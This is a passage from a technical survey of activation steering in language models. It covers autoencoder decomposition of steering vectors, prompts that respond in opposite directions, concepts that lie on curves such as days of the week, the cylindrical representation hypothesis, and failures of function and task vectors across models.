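A zero vector contains no features, so any autoencoder features that activate on it come entirely from the bias b_enc. The corrigibility vector is much shorter than an ordinary activation, so the bias dominates its decomposition too. Anyone who labelled these features would be interpreting the autoencoder's bias, not the steering vector.

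Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem. Ordinary activations contain components that are present whatever the text is about. For example, activations are strongly negative on average along the direction for feature 4888, and the autoencoder has learned a bias of 86.20 to compensate. Subtracting one average activation from another to make a steering vector removes these constant components. The autoencoder's bias then compensates for a component the vector lacks, and scaling the vector can't restore it.

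A steering vector can also reduce features, but the autoencoder cannot represent this because it allows only non-negative amounts. Among the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour. One of these, feature 14004, received an activation of zero when the autoencoder decomposed the vector, while feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set, appeared to be part of it. The two feature directions have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so reducing feature 14004 looks like adding feature 3517.

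Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0), and its activation is 1 in examples with the behaviour and 3 in examples without it. The difference is (−2, 0). If feature B has direction (−0.82, 0.57), its dot product with this difference is 1.64. Without a bias, an autoencoder that computes feature activations from dot products would give A an activation of zero and B a substantial one, although neither set of examples contained B.

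Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results. In the example, this gives −2 for feature A and 0 for feature B. The autoencoder then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, each activation has its own reconstruction error, so the errors may accumulate. The resulting features would also describe the contrast between the examples, and one would still have to show that a vector rebuilt from them steers as well as the original.

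Later work has often avoided the decomposition by steering with single feature directions. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B that strongly affected the model's behaviour when the prompt contradicted what the model had learned. Adding the feature's direction at earlier layers had a comparable effect. Nearby layers also contained features with similar directions, though both the similarity and the steering effect tended to fall with distance from layer 28. The paper interprets this as evidence that the behaviour takes shape over a range of layers. The effect at earlier layers has a simpler explanation, because a vector added there stays in the residual stream and can still reach layer 28. So even when steering with a single, recognizable feature works, it doesn't show which layer represents the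 concept.

### What successful steering shows about representation

A successful steering experiment shows that later layers respond to a vector by producing the behaviour, but not that the model uses this vector to represent the concept, because adding many other vectors could have had the same effect.

Vectors that have the same effect when added can have different effects when their directions are removed. Suppose the model represents a concept along *v* = (1, 0), and later layers ignore the second coordinate. For any input, adding *v* + *w* = (1, 5) has the same effect as adding *v*. If the activation is (3, 0), removing its component along *v* gives (0, 0), so the concept is gone. Removing its component along *v* + *w* instead gives about (2.88, −0.58), which leaves 96% of the concept in place, because *v* + *w* points mostly along the coordinate that later layers ignore.

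The same test would be hard for the code vectors to pass. If each had a cosine of 0.035 with a true code direction, removing any one of them would remove only about 0.1% of the component along that direction. The necessity tests for refusal, sentiment and clarifying questions are therefore better evidence about how the model represents these concepts than the tests that add the corresponding vectors. But they don't identify a unique direction either, as the refusal cones show. Removing a vector can also change the behaviour by disturbing a dormant direction.

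Vectors from different datasets can also be similar without controlling the behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different sets of questions had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance, but steering with them had no effect on behaviour. The vectors evidently captured something the datasets shared, but it did not control the behaviour.

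Researchers therefore need evidence from unsteered text to claim that a vector that steers a behaviour also represents a concept. The activations' component along the vector should change with the concept across different kinds of text, and changing that component within its normal range should affect the behaviour. Directional patching tests the second condition. A mean-difference vector is more likely to meet the first because it is computed from real activations, whereas a vector trained only for its effect on the output is not, even if it steers well.

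## Where a single straight direction fails

A steering vector that works on average may have no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Researchers have offered several geometric explanations. The training examples may point in conflicting directions, the concept may lie along a curve, or other concepts may interfere with it.

### Prompts that respond in opposite ways

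The first systematic measurements came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, each testing for one trait. A question about short-sightedness, for example, offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. They built difference-in-means vectors for Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, added them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and recorded

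m = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(answer without it).

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to *m* against steering strength. A prompt with a negative slope is called "anti-steerable" because the vector makes the intended answer less likely.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable. The slopes usually clustered around one value when a vector worked well on average, but often formed two clusters, sometimes with one below zero, when it worked poorly. A weak average can therefore result from strong effects in opposite directions cancelling out. But a negative slope doesn't always change the model's answer, because *m* may start far from zero.

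Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steerability on the original and changed prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, although the vectors were weaker on the changed prompts on average. The vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

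Traits that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, though two models are a small sample. For the traits that hardly responded in either direction, they suggest that the data may be poor, the model may not represent the trait linearly, or one label may cover several behaviours the model represents separately.

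### When the training examples disagree

A difference-in-means vector can work for only a few prompts if the individual differences point in opposing directions. Suppose each prompt's answer depends on how far steering moves the activation along that prompt's own difference, and that three pairs of examples have the activation difference (4, 1) while two have (−4, 1). The mean difference is (0.8, 1), which has length 1.3, while each individual difference has length 4.1.

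| Individual difference | Number of pairs | Cosine with the mean | Effect of adding the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 3 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| (−4, 1) | 2 | −0.42 | −0.53 |

The mean pushes two of the five prompts the wrong way and moves the other three only a quarter as far as their own difference would. Quadrupling the strength gives those three nearly their full shift, but it also quadruples the error on the other two. If the difference for those two had been (4, −1), the mean would have been (4, 0.2), and its cosine with each of the five differences would have been above 0.95.

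The first coordinate in the example might represent whether the answer with the trait was "Yes" or "No", in which case using equal numbers of each would cancel it. Tan and colleagues balanced their data in this way, but some vectors still worked much better when the intended answer was a particular word or letter. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No", while the easier letter varied between datasets. These biases explained much of the variation between prompts in some datasets and little in others. Balancing would not remove such a bias if the word's contribution were larger in one half of the data than in the other, or if later layers responded differently to the same vector on prompts with different intended answers.

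This fits Braun's finding that steering is more reliable when the individual differences point in similar directions. Braun measures this agreement by the average cosine between each difference and the mean difference, which is 0.31 in the example. In the six least steerable of Braun's datasets, some differences were orthogonal to the steering vector.

Collecting more examples would probably not help much. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. This is expected even when the differences agree poorly. If equally long differences each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with their true mean, the average of 250 of them has a similarity of about 0.98 with that mean. Averaging then estimates the mean accurately, but the mean still matches most prompts poorly. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, for instance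 with instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and traits that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for properties of the training activations that predict steerability. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

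|v|² / (total variance with the trait + total variance without it),

where the total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. They compared it with Braun's measure of agreement and with two others. Manifold capacity is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the two groups of activations. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the individual differences vary over. The table gives the correlation of each measure with steerability.

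| Measure | Range across the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with the mean | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Part of the correlation between the signal-to-noise ratio and steerability may come from how steerability is defined, as a slope that measures the effect per unit of strength. If the vectors keep their original lengths, a longer one pushes further at the same strength. Length also appears in the numerator of the ratio, so it could raise both measures. Differences in length can't explain why some prompts respond in the wrong direction, but the study measured average responses, not individual reversals.

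To find out why the ratio predicts steering, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from one known trait direction and a random selection of overlapping features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction, but almost no correlation with how much the feature directions overlapped. They conclude that steering works to the extent that the mean difference recovers the true direction.

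The artificial data were built with a single correct direction, so they can't show that real models have one. Differences that point in opposite directions also lower the ratio, because their mean is short and their variance is large. A low ratio may therefore mean that noise obscures the right direction, or that no single direction suits all the prompts.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Engels and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. No fixed vector can move every day to the next one, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. The seven steps together lead back to the start, so their average is zero. Rotating the circle by about 51 degrees would advance every day correctly, but a rotation adds a different vector to each day.

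A vector can still connect two particular days, although the straight line between them leaves the circle. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and each day's logit is five times the dot product of the activation with that day's position. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the probabilities are:

| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
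| Along the circle | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| Straight line | 14% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% |

The straight line passes near the centre of the circle, where the activation contains little information about which day it is. If the activation stayed on the circle, the model would assign nearly all its probability to Tuesday or Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities. The curves for days and months formed loops, while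 those for letters and ages had two ends.

They then replaced the activation with 50 successive points from one answer to another, along either the curve or a straight line. Probability moved through the intermediate answers in order along the curve, but along the straight line it often jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and sometimes an unrelated token became more likely than any of the answers.

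The circle in the example produces blurred probabilities but no such jumps. Jumps can occur when the curve bends through more dimensions. For instance, if Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday had orthogonal vectors, moving in a straight line from Monday to Wednesday would never raise Tuesday's score.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues computed the distance between the steered probabilities *p* and the closest distribution *q* on the curve of unsteered outputs,

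−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

which is zero when the two are identical. The first two rows of the table give this distance averaged along the path. The last two show how well distances between activations match distances between outputs along their own curve.

| | Days | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural outputs, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Distance from natural outputs, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
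| Correlation, distance along the activation curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation, straight-line distance | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The curved path has a built-in advantage because it passes through or close to the average activation for every intermediate answer. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. For days, they explained 77% of the curve's variation, compared with 42% for the straight line. The search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, so it could not have found any equally good paths outside those 32.

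Both paths have the same endpoints, so the straight one also reaches the intended answer. It performs worse at the points in between, which matters if someone wants a moderate effect. The experiment also differs from ordinary steering because it replaces the activation instead of adding the same vector to it for every prompt.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a continuous quantity by giving Llama-3.2-1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the mean increased from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations followed a curve.

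One experiment used a difference-in-means vector built from the average last-layer activations for means of 300 and 700. Adding part of this vector to the activations for 300 could move the output mean to 500, as intended, but it also made the output distribution much wider. Following the curve of activations instead moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

Curvature alone doesn't explain this widening. Without the final normalization, moving halfway between two last-layer activations would average their logits. For ideal normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and the same standard deviation σ, the average log-probability is, apart from a constant,

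−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4σ²) = −(x − 500)² / (2σ²) + constant.

This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original width. The widening must therefore come from the normalization or from the model's probabilities not being exactly normal, for instance by falling too slowly far from the mean.

Ordinary text can also put the model in a state of high uncertainty, where its output distribution is wide. When the mean of the numbers in the prompt suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's output mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. The straight path may not lead to the same state, however.

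The probes give clearer evidence against a single direction for the whole range. A set of linear probes identified which of nine means the list had with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to tell a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further from those values. A linear probe could easily read the mean at each point on the curve, but the direction it needed changed along the curve. Steering with the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 again moved the outputs away from the intended distributions. When Sarfati and colleagues let the direction change with the mean, the width of the output distribution stayed roughly constant between 300 and 500.

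These experiments cover simple concepts with a natural order. It is unclear whether traits such as sycophancy also lie along curves. To test this, researchers would first need a way to grade such traits as finely as numbers or dates.

### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain differences between prompts while keeping the linear representation hypothesis's claim that each concept has a fixed direction. They drop its requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal, because there are more concepts than dimensions and some must overlap.

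Let *r* be the activation for a particular prompt, and *r_c* the activation for a fluent reply that expresses the target concept. The hypothesis describes the difference as a sum of contributions from many concepts:

r_c − r = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ.

This difference is the axis of the cylinder. Each contribution has one part along the axis and one perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel because the contributions' sum lies on the axis. A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely lies exactly on any one prompt's axis, and its perpendicular part may favour the target concept or a competing one.

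Suppose the target concept contributes (1, 1) and a competing concept contributes (1, −1), so the axis is (2, 0). The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) have the same length and the same cosine of 0.89 with the axis. But

(1, 0.5) = 0.75 · (1, 1) + 0.25 · (1, −1),

(1, −0.5) = 0.25 · (1, 1) + 0.75 · (1, −1).

Only (1, 0.5) adds more of the target than of its competitor. Gao and colleagues summarize the many perpendicular directions as a plane and divide it into sectors where steering is more or less effective. They argue that we can measure the size of a vector's perpendicular part but can't identify the sectors from the axis. In the example, the same axis could also come from a single concept pointing along (1, 0).

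The hypothesis could explain why two vectors that are equally close to the ideal direction have different effects, but it can't by itself explain why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another. If each concept had a fixed direction and the model read it linearly, adding the vector would change the target concept's score equally on every prompt. Gao and colleagues therefore also assume that steering works only if the target concept outweighs the competing concepts, whose strengths differ between prompts.

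They tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat. In one experiment, they gradually removed the part of the steering vector perpendicular to each prompt's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This agrees with their prediction, but removing part of a vector also shortens it. If the vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, removing the whole perpendicular part would make it 70% shorter, so we would expect a weaker effect and less damage under any theory.

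If the axis determined which sectors were effective, prompts with similar axes should respond similarly. They also tested this by comparing, for pairs of test prompts, the similarity of the two axes with the difference in the strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, which was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the axis doesn't predict the response, but noise in judging when the concept first appears could hide a relationship.

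A third test used the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis. After correcting for the vector's length, steerability should follow sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ for some positive *m* and *n*. Gao and colleagues varied *m* + *n* and chose the best-fitting split each time. The correlation had a single peak, as predicted. But a formula with two adjustable exponents can fit many patterns, so this is weak evidence for a cylinder in particular.

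In one experiment, researchers optimized steering vectors of different lengths for individual prompts and mapped how well the model produced a target sentence as they varied the vector around the axis. Some sectors consistently helped and others hindered. But in any smooth network, moving one way from a point will usually make a sentence more likely, and moving the opposite way will make it less likely. Sectors that remain stable over longer distances are more informative, though they don't show that overlapping concepts are the cause.

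### When an approximate direction is enough

Most of these findings are compatible with straight steering. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. On the circle of days, the midpoint of a straight line between neighbouring days is 90% as far from the centre as the days themselves, compared with 22% for days three steps apart. If someone only wants to move from ordinary answers to refusals, a vector that connects the two may be enough, even if the outputs in between are odd.

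The vector also doesn't have to match every prompt closely. If its cosine with the direction a prompt responds to is 0.3, the effect has the right sign and is 30% as large as it could be. Reversals become common only when responses vary a lot across prompts compared with their average. If the slopes are normally distributed, about 2% of prompts are anti-steerable when the average slope is twice the standard deviation, 16% when the two are equal, and half when the average is zero.

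Tan and colleagues note that a failure to steer doesn't necessarily refute the linear hypothesis, because a concept may have a direction that the training examples don't isolate. Bhattarai and Alhanai's results are compatible with this view. In the example with five pairs, the prompts may involve two different linear features under one label, in which case a separate vector for each group would work.

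A better estimate of the average can't help when prompts need pushes in opposite directions, and no single vector can shift every day of the week to the next. Researchers could tell a mixture of linear features from a curve by grouping prompts with similar activation differences and building a vector for each group. If a few fixed vectors worked on new prompts from their own groups, the behaviour would probably be a mixture of linear features. A curve would be the better description if the best direction kept turning as the concept's value changed.

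It is also unclear how reliably anyone can predict which behaviours a straight vector will control. Gao and colleagues cite work by Bas and Novak (2025) in which measures of separation did not consistently predict whether steering succeeded.

### Failures that differ between models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These vectors carry a task that a model has learned from examples in its prompt. The 11 tasks included giving antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and translating words.

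They compared a model's accuracy with the vector and no examples to its accuracy with five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | Fully recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
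| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures favour the methods because they use the best layer for each combination. The tuned function vectors also use the best strength and number of attention heads. Even so, a quarter of the combinations failed to recover half of the accuracy.

Function vectors rely on the assumption that a small group of heads carries the task, which was often false. When Mistral-v0.3 7B had to name capital cities, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. Translation from English needed more heads than translation into English. Function vectors generally worked better in models trained further after pretraining, such as by instruction tuning, while task vectors worked worse. Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that explained the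 differences.

These results cast some doubt on Tan and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from two models, that steerability is mainly a property of the dataset, although the tasks and methods were different. They also suggest that some failures have little to do with straight lines or curves. A task vector replaces an activation with one that the model produced on an ordinary prompt, so the activation itself isn't artificial at that token and layer. When a task vector fails, the model may have spread the task over several tokens or layers, so that a single vector at one position carries only part of it.
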